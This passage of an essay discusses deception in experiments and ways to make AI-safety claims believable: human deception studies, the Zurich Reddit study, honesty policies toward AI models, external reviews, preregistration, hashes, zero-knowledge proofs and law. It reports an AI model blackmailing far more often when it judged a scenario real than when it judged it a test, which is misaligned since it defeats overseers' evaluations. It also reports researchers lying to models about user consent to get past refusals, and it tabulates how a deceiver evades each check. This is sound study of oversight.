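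The difference was clearest among women. Only 43 per cent of those deceived returned, compared with 66 per cent of the others, and this result survived a correction for the number of comparisons the researchers had made. Deceived men were more likely to return than other men, but the evidence was weak. Bad luck also seemed to matter. Among players whose pay depended on the last round, when partners tended to be stingy, 40 per cent of the deceived returned, compared with 62 per cent of the rest, although this result didn't survive the correction. Perhaps the deceived players suspected that the researchers had cheated them out of money as well.

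The people who returned played three more games. Those who had been deceived were about as generous and cooperative as the others. But nine of the 65 deceived players (14 per cent) made inconsistent choices between gambles, compared with two of the 77 others (3 per cent), which may mean the deceived players had stopped taking the research seriously. Almost half the original players never came back, so the experiment can't show whether deception changed how people played or only which people returned. Jamison and colleagues concluded that their results gave the ban "qualified support".

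Later authors have sometimes overstated the result. Gneezy, for example, writes that significantly fewer people returned after being deceived, which is true of the women but not of the whole group.

### Suspicious people often behave the same

Most later studies have found that deception affects what people believe about researchers more than how they behave. In 2012 Davide Barrera and Brent Simpson ran a similar experiment in a social psychology laboratory and lost only 8 per cent of their subjects between rounds. The subjects they had deceived came to think deception was more common, but played no differently.

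Rahwan and colleagues tested a milder deception on more than 2,000 online workers, who could earn up to 50 cents by misreporting coin flips or the roll of a die. The researchers told some workers the real purpose of the study, told others very little, and gave others a false purpose. To arouse suspicion, they told one group that the study was about "Juggling Clowns". None of this reliably changed how much people cheated. Workers who remembered being deceived in earlier studies were more suspicious but cheated no more than the others.

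*To deceive or not to deceive*, from the Psychonomic Society, summarises work by a third team, Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch, who used no deception. They asked more than 600 people about their past experiences and had them play games for money. People who had been deceived before were not more suspicious, and suspicious people did not play differently. The team thinks it may be time to end economists' ban on deception. But the study would have missed anyone who had stopped volunteering because they hated being deceived.

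These results count against the strongest version of the economists' argument, that deceiving one subject makes everyone else's data unreliable, but they don't show that deception leaves trust unharmed. The subjects risked a few dollars at most, and people who doubt a researcher may still play a game normally when they have so little to lose. Someone deciding whether to believe a warning about a dangerous AI model has much more to lose by trusting the wrong person.

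Telling deceived people the truth, as the rules require, can also make them less trusting. In another psychology experiment, researchers told only half of their deceived subjects about the deception straight away. Those subjects became more suspicious than the rest, and still were three months later. Never telling anyone would preserve more trust until the secret came out, but it would also turn the psychologists' rules into the esoteric morality that Sidgwick described.

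Researchers can sometimes avoid lying to subjects by telling them that part of the experiment is fictional. Gneezy describes a study in which Catherine Eckel and Rick Wilson wanted to observe people playing with both real and simulated partners. They told subjects that one partner was real and the other simulated, without saying which, then asked them to play with both and paid them only for the game with the real one.

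### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A much larger deception became public in 2025. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments under 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI was outside the laboratory, where people know they are being observed.

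*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account that looked human posted the winner. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. Some replies used only the post. Others also used a profile of the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

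After excluding deleted posts, the researchers had 478 left. Personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for replies based only on the post, 9 per cent for those from the specially trained model and about 3 per cent for human comments. So profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made almost no difference. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from good arguments and how much from invented identities, such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

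The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, and apologised. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that "given the high societal importance of this topic" it was crucial to do it even against the rules. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators replied that they are happy to help researchers who ask first, but that this team had manipulated members instead of observing them. The moderators also denied that the deception was necessary, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they pointed to an OpenAI study that had used a simulated version of the forum. They also complained that the Zurich team had added personalisation without a new ethics review.

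A simulation would not have answered quite the same question, because raters who know they are in a study may react differently from someone defending an opinion in public. But the researchers could have asked the forum for permission. A Retraction Watch reader, drawing on Bok, suggested asking members whether they would accept some deceptive posts for research, without saying when. The reader expected them to refuse, but said this was no excuse for not asking.

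Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan beforehand, as part of a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but declined to block publication, saying that the study yielded important insights and the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers then decided not to publish and that the university said it would review how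 it assesses such projects.

The deception therefore prevented the publication it was meant to make possible, though a draft of the results had already circulated. It may have harmed the forum more than the researchers. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people there would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Nobody appears to have measured this. The researchers had reported, as evidence of how well AI can blend in, that no member ever suspected their accounts. Members who read that have reason to doubt any moving personal story on the forum, even if it is true.

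### When the subject is an AI model

The Zurich team also deceived the AI models by telling them that the forum's users had consented to the study, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The team presumably did this to keep the models from refusing to write the comments.

AI researchers constantly deceive the models they test, often for good reasons. The only safe way to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, or would sabotage its successor, is to stage the situation. A model has no memory of earlier tests unless someone gives it one, so it can't grow suspicious the way a student who remembers past experiments can. But developers train new models on text that includes published accounts of how people tested the old ones. New models can therefore learn suspicion from those accounts, and deception by one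 laboratory can affect the models of every other laboratory that trains on such text.

Models are already good at recognising tests. In 2025, when researchers asked leading models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, the models did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Testers also count how often a model remarks, unprompted, that it seems to be in a test. They have reported rates from about a tenth of runs to more than half, depending on the model and how contrived the scenario was. These counts miss any model that notices a test but doesn't mention it.

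This matters if models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In one version of the blackmail study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in less than 7 per cent of those where it concluded it was a test. Its stated conclusion may not have caused the difference, but a gap that large is a reason to distrust reassuring results.

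Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in only 2.8 per cent of all tests, and its developer will underestimate the danger by a factor of more than three. More realistic tests would narrow the gap for a while, but they would also teach later models that even a convincing situation may be fake.

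That creates another problem if people ever need a model to believe them. A company might want to offer a model something it values in return for revealing that its goals differ from the company's. Suppose the model would gain 100 from the reward and lose 1 by confessing. It should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 1 per cent likely to be real. If researchers have staged 999 fake offers for every real one, and the model can't tell them apart, the chance is 0.1 per cent and it should refuse.

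### Policies for being honest with AI systems

The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden has proposed that companies adopt rules about when they will be honest with their models. He accepts that most staged tests should continue, so he looks for a small area that companies could keep free of deception. He proposes, for example, that they never lie to models about deals. Researchers could still place a model in a fictional office full of scheming executives, but they could not falsely offer to reward it for confessing.

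Finnveden also suggests that a company choose a string of text and never deceive a model in any conversation that contains it. The company would block outsiders from using the string. Finally, he proposes compensating models that lose something by helping people, especially if someone had deceived them. A model that expected compensation could risk believing offers, because it would lose little if one were false.

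Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into a policy a company could adopt. A pair of tags would mark statements that the company guarantees it is not using to deceive. Only a few designated administrators could use the tags, and the company would log each use. A compliance officer would review the logs and publish a quarterly report, and employees could report violations without retaliation. The company would also train new models on its records of how it had used the tags, without removing examples of its own violations.

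Outside the tags, researchers could go on inventing situations. The company would make sure its released models understand the policy and remember it when someone offers them a deal. If it created a version that didn't know about the policy, it would not make that version false offers of cooperation. It would also save its released models, and the prompts it had used to deceive models in tests, so it could compensate the models later. Forethought makes an exception for a model that must withstand every possible trick. Testers could lie to such a model even inside the tags, but only after training it not to trust them.

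One objection is that a model cannot check any of this, because the company that makes the promise also controls what the model reads, and the policy itself could be part of a test. Forethought answers that an advanced model might be able to tell years of genuine public argument about a policy from a forgery, and suggests adopting a policy early so that such a record can build up. That is plausible, but the record would also include the companies' other promises. A model that had read about Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause would have the same reason as anyone else to question whether the company would keep this one when doing so went against its interests.

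Some critics object to making any deals with AI. They fear that a dangerous model could use people's sense of obligation to manipulate them, that researchers would start negotiating on their own, and that the rewards would go to whichever models argued best for them. These are good reasons to limit who may make an offer, as Forethought does with its administrators. But they don't justify false offers, which would make real ones harder to believe without making a model any less manipulative.

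The policy would also rule out some useful experiments. Researchers could not test how a model responds to an offer of a reward for confessing unless they delivered the reward. Finnveden thinks this is a small loss, because they can still tempt models to misbehave in many other ways. Forethought is less sure of the details. It spent only a few days on its draft, and warns that a company could do lasting damage to trust by adopting a rule and then having to break it.

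Companies have so far put only parts of this into practice. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, which would make later compensation possible, although it gave other reasons as well. Ryan Greenblatt, working with Anthropic, made Claude a real offer of a reward if it objected to its training, and he kept his main commitments. When Claude asked to speak to the employee responsible for model welfare, that employee explained the whole situation.

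Even then, the original prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. Finnveden suggests that future experimenters add a disclaimer telling the model that some of what it has read may be untrue but that these particular promises will be kept. Eckel and Wilson gave their human subjects a similar warning. Finnveden contrasts Greenblatt's experiment with an earlier one, in which researchers invited a model they had trained to hide a harmful behaviour to confess, and did not follow through when it confessed.

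## Making results believable without trusting the reporter

Neither an AI model that doubts a company's offer nor a voter who doubts its safety report can inspect the company's records. The simplest remedy is to let an outsider inspect them and report back, as one reader of datawitch's AI-box game proposed doing with the log. Researchers can also file their plans in advance or prove part of what they say mathematically, and the law can punish false statements. These methods matter most when the reporter has a strong motive to deceive, but some of them stop working in that situation.

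### When Anthropic must let outsiders in

In external review, outsiders examine more of a company's evidence than the public sees. Anthropic needs such reviewers because it removes passages from its Risk Reports before publishing them. Under version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic may do this for reasons such as obeying the law, protecting trade secrets or someone's privacy, and keeping dangerous information from the public. It must disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, so readers know when something has been withheld. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

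Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a Risk Report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Williams and Freund call this a very high bar. The report must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

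In a compulsory review, the reviewer gets a nearly complete report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments must cover whether the redactions were reasonable and whether they hide anything that matters to a disagreement. The reviewer may not reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Trust must approve them.

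It is unclear whether Anthropic's next Risk Report will meet the first condition. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its sale of shares, the company announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met it. Both statements can be true, but the rule, read literally, depends on the models a report covers. Anthropic could therefore announce that it had met the threshold and still not have to let anyone review the next report.

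### What METR found

Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy did not require. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the full report, an internal review, written answers and staff interviews. The report concerned the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In March 2026 METR reviewed the full text of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

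METR does not always agree with Anthropic. In February, Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) published its view that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

A review METR published in November is the best example of what a reader of the full text can catch. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speed-up at less than double. Doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using numbers from the private report,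 METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

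Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, but it could mislead readers because it left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was. There is no evidence that anyone intended this. Anthropic gave METR the private version, and a company planning to deceive the public would be unlikely to give a reviewer the means to expose it.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. By contrast, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google,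 Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few cases it identified.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the November study. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, and that METR admits readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

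Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up too. These reasons are sensible, but the redactions serve Anthropic's business as well as the public, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

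### Could a company fool its reviewers?

A review replaces trust in the company with trust in the reviewer, but only for records the reviewer can check. After the 2025 pilot, METR said it had assumed Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. A company might try to game a review if it believed its secret was protecting humanity.

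Letting reviewers choose which records to see makes falsified results harder to hide. Suppose a company has falsified 10 per cent of its test records, and a reviewer picks 20 at random and checks them thoroughly. The chance that the sample contains no false records is about 12 per cent. If the company has falsified only 1 per cent, the chance rises to 82 per cent, so the reviewer would need a much larger sample. If the company picks the 20 records, the check is worthless. Even a random sample covers only the records the company discloses, and someone could run embarrassing tests on a separate computer and leave them out.

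The reviewer also needs to be able to disagree with the company without losing the access its work depends on. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but companies give it access to their models and free computing to run them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports critics' worry that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and contrasts METR with bank examiners. An AI company can refuse to let METR back in after a bad report, which a bank can't do to its examiners. So far Anthropic hasn't punished METR for disagreeing. It gave METR 11 weeks of access after the critical review in May, and has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

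Anthropic has also tried using its own AI as a reviewer. Before publishing the August report, it had Claude Mythos 5 check the section on misaligned models, with access to many internal messages, confidential documents and the company's code. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Claude finished in 24 minutes and found no claims it thought the authors knew were false. It found one passage more reassuring than the evidence warranted, because a system for excluding certain data from training had repeatedly failed.

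An AI reviewer could check far more messages than a person could, and a company might show it secrets that it would never show a rival's former employee. But Anthropic trained this reviewer and decided what it could read. The review would be more convincing if an outside body chose the model and the questions and could confirm that nobody had tampered with either.

### Filing the plan first

Preregistration limits what researchers can do after they see their data. Before an experiment, they file a dated plan, usually in a public registry, stating what they expect, how many trials they will run and how they will analyse the results. Readers can then compare the plan with the finished paper.

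Committing to an analysis plan before seeing the results prevents researchers from reporting only the results that suit them. If a researcher measures 20 unrelated things that have no real effect, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing significant, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Without a plan, she can report that one and leave out the rest. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96 per cent of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of papers that journals had agreed to publish before anyone knew the results. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for the second kind of paper, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

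Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. She registers a plan to give the same task to 1,000 agents, half of which will first see a teammate cheat and get away with it. She will then compare how often the two halves cheat.

A researcher who follows a registered plan can't search the finished data for whichever comparison looks most alarming, or stop collecting data when the results suit her. That is an advantage over the blackmail study, in which researchers kept rewriting the scenario until the models misbehaved. But a researcher can do that rewriting before registering the plan. The plan doesn't show how many tasks the researcher tried before choosing the ones in it, or whether those tasks resemble the work companies give to agents.

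Preregistration doesn't stop fraud. A researcher can run the experiment secretly, see the result and then register a plan to find it. A researcher can also register ten plans and publish only the successful one. Readers may find the other nine in a public registry, though some registries let researchers keep a plan private for years. Someone willing to invent data can also make the data fit the plan. Preregistration therefore works best on honest people who might otherwise fool themselves, and least well on people with a strong motive to lie.

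Outside replication protects much better against a liar, because other people collect new data. If independent teams gave the same task to the same models and found about as much cheating, the first researcher's honesty would hardly matter. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because a small change in wording can change a model's behavior a lot, as nostalgebraist found with the blackmail scenario. The original researcher should therefore publish the exact prompts, settings and model versions.

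Replication also requires access to the model. Companies retire old models and may never release others, so nobody outside Anthropic, for example, can rerun its tests on an internal model unless the company agrees. The people repeating an experiment may also share the original author's fears. A replication is more convincing when it is done by someone who expects it to fail, particularly if both sides agree beforehand on what result would change their minds.

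### Hashes

A researcher sometimes needs to keep a document secret and prove later that she had it all along. She can do this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, always produces a fingerprint 64 characters long. If she changes "10 trials" to "2 trials" in the document, the new fingerprint will look unrelated to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different documents with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

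She first adds a long random string to the document, so that nobody can discover its contents by guessing likely texts and hashing each one. She then publishes the hash of the combined text somewhere that records the date. When secrecy is no longer necessary, she publishes the document and the random string. Anyone can then recompute the hash, and if it matches, the document existed on that date and has not changed since.

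Anthropic used this method in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found serious flaws in widely used software, most of them still unfixed. Anthropic described a few and published hashes of its reports on others, promising to release those reports after the software's owners had time to fix the flaws. Once a report is out, readers can confirm that Anthropic had it in April. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, but other security researchers can test that. It also doesn't show how much human help the model had.

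The same technique would suit companies that announce a discovery but withhold the details, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with cryptography in December. A hash of a dated report would let people check years later what a company knew when it made its announcement. If the players of an AI-box game published a hash of the log as soon as they finished, nobody could edit it afterwards without being detected, though the players could still have staged the whole conversation.

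A dishonest person can also commit to several incompatible documents. To appear to have predicted the answers to four yes-or-no questions, he can write out all 16 possible combinations, publish a hash of each under different names, and later reveal only the correct one. The defence is to publish a single numbered list of hashes with a date for revealing each document, so that a missing document looks suspicious. A hash remains secure however strongly someone wants to cheat, but it only shows that a particular file existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since.

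### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a claim is true without revealing why. In a well-known example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If she is right every time, he can be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which is red.

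Modern versions do this for computer programs. Someone runs a public program on a secret input and publishes the output with a short proof that the program produced it. A reader can check the proof quickly without seeing the input.

Google's quantum researchers used a zero-knowledge proof in March 2026, when they announced that a future quantum computer could break Bitcoin's elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources than experts had thought. Their evidence was a new circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer to carry out. They didn't want attackers to have the circuit, so they published a hash of it instead. They also wrote an ordinary program that tested the circuit on thousands of inputs and counted its operations. The proof showed that a circuit with that hash had passed the tests and stayed within the stated limits.

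Google's announcement also included an estimate that the proof did not cover: that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do the job in minutes. That estimate depends on assumptions about machines nobody has built yet, and readers have to judge it for themselves.

Google's program also had bugs that let a bad input pass its tests. In April the security firm Trail of Bits used them to publish a proof that it had a much better circuit than Google's, though it had no such circuit. The cryptography correctly proved that the program had accepted an input, but the program was faulty. Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits did not dispute Google's scientific claims. A zero-knowledge proof can therefore be relied on even when its author has every reason to lie, provided that experts can read the program and have checked that passing its tests means what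 the author says it means.

### Why an experiment is harder to prove than a theorem

Mathematicians can get stronger assurance than either of these methods provides, usually without secrecy. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack equal balls. The proof depended on long computer calculations. After years, a panel of referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was right but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof so a computer could verify every logical step, and his team finished in 2014.

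AI companies now publish proofs in Lean, a language designed so that a computer can check them. A small program, which many people have examined, accepts each step only if it follows from the previous ones, so it doesn't matter whether the author is honest, wants to impress investors or is an AI. A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem the author claims to have proved, and that the author hasn't added an unjustified assumption. But the statement may be only a page long even if the proof runs to millions of lines.

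A valid proof establishes a theorem even if the mathematician failed 999 times first, but a genuine transcript can't settle a behavioural experiment on its own. If a researcher runs a test 1,000 times and the model cheats once, publishing only that transcript would badly mislead people about how the model behaves. A hash can show that nobody altered the transcript, and a zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a particular model produced it, but neither would reveal the other 999 runs.

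To rule out selective reporting, someone has to record every run as it happens. A laboratory could number its runs and include in each record the hash of the previous one, so that deleting a run would break the chain. An outside body could hold the latest hash. The laboratory could still run exploratory tests on another machine, so a thorough system would also have to account for the laboratory's computers. This would be a lot of trouble for an ordinary paper, but it might be worthwhile for a test that decides whether a company may release a dangerous model.

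### What the law requires in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. If they redact a required document before publishing it, they must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

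The prohibition does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception protects a company that honestly underestimates a danger. It shouldn't protect someone who lies to save the world, because good faith normally requires a person to believe what he says, even if his motive is benevolent.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers only injuries or deaths from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, which injured nobody, would probably not have qualified.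 The reports are confidential, but the state will publish anonymous summaries from 2027.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a false report let a company release a product three months early and earn an extra $100 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The company may be more afraid of what an investigation would uncover.

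In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act independently for long periods. When a company writes its own promises, it can make them vague, which leaves the law less to enforce.

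From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general will be able to sue developers that fail to report or make false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Under securities law, anyone who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement was false or misleading about something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive. For later statements, investors generally have to show intent or recklessness. Anthropic announced in a registration statement that it had met its research threshold, so it had a strong financial reason to get the claim right.

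In AI cases, US regulators have used securities law mainly against firms that exaggerated their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over such claims. Securities law protects investors, so it is less useful against a lie that endangers the public without affecting the share price.

### European rules and whistleblowers

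The EU's AI Act goes further by letting officials check for themselves. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which would show how willing it is to use these powers.

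Officials can demand a document only if they suspect it exists, and employees are often the only people who can tell them. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not give the same protection to employees who go to a newspaper, or to most employees in other roles.

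Companies can also use contracts to silence people. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. It also promises to protect staff who report breaches of its safety framework, and to send reports about the officer in charge of the framework to at least one board member.

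Whistleblowers are the best defence against a large secret, since they know what the company left out of its records. Suppose 200 employees read a full Risk Report that contains a lie they could all recognise. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87 per cent. But colleagues influence each other. If they all believe that the truth would help a reckless competitor or cause a panic, they may all stay silent, and adding more readers will make little difference. A determined deceiver can also let only five people know the truth, which cuts the chance of exposure to about 5 per cent even if they decide independently.

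The table compares how well each method detects false claims, selective reporting and concealed events, and how someone with a very strong motive might get around it.

| Method | False claims | Selective reporting | Concealed events | How a determined deceiver could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External review | Yes, where the reviewer can check original records | Often | Only if the reviewer can search freely | Keep records from the reviewer |
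| Preregistration | No | Yes, if it happens after registration | No | Run the experiment first or invent data |
| Outside replication | Usually | Often | No | Refuse access to the model |
| Hash | Only later changes to a document | No, unless there is a complete list | No | Commit to a false document or to several versions |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the exact claim | No | No | Exploit a faulty program or prove something less than the headline |
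| Machine-checked mathematics | Yes, for the stated theorem | Selection doesn't affect validity | Not applicable | Describe the theorem misleadingly |
| Legal duties and penalties | Yes, if investigators get the evidence | If it is materially misleading | If the law requires a report | Accept the penalty or destroy the evidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tell very few people, or only those who agree |
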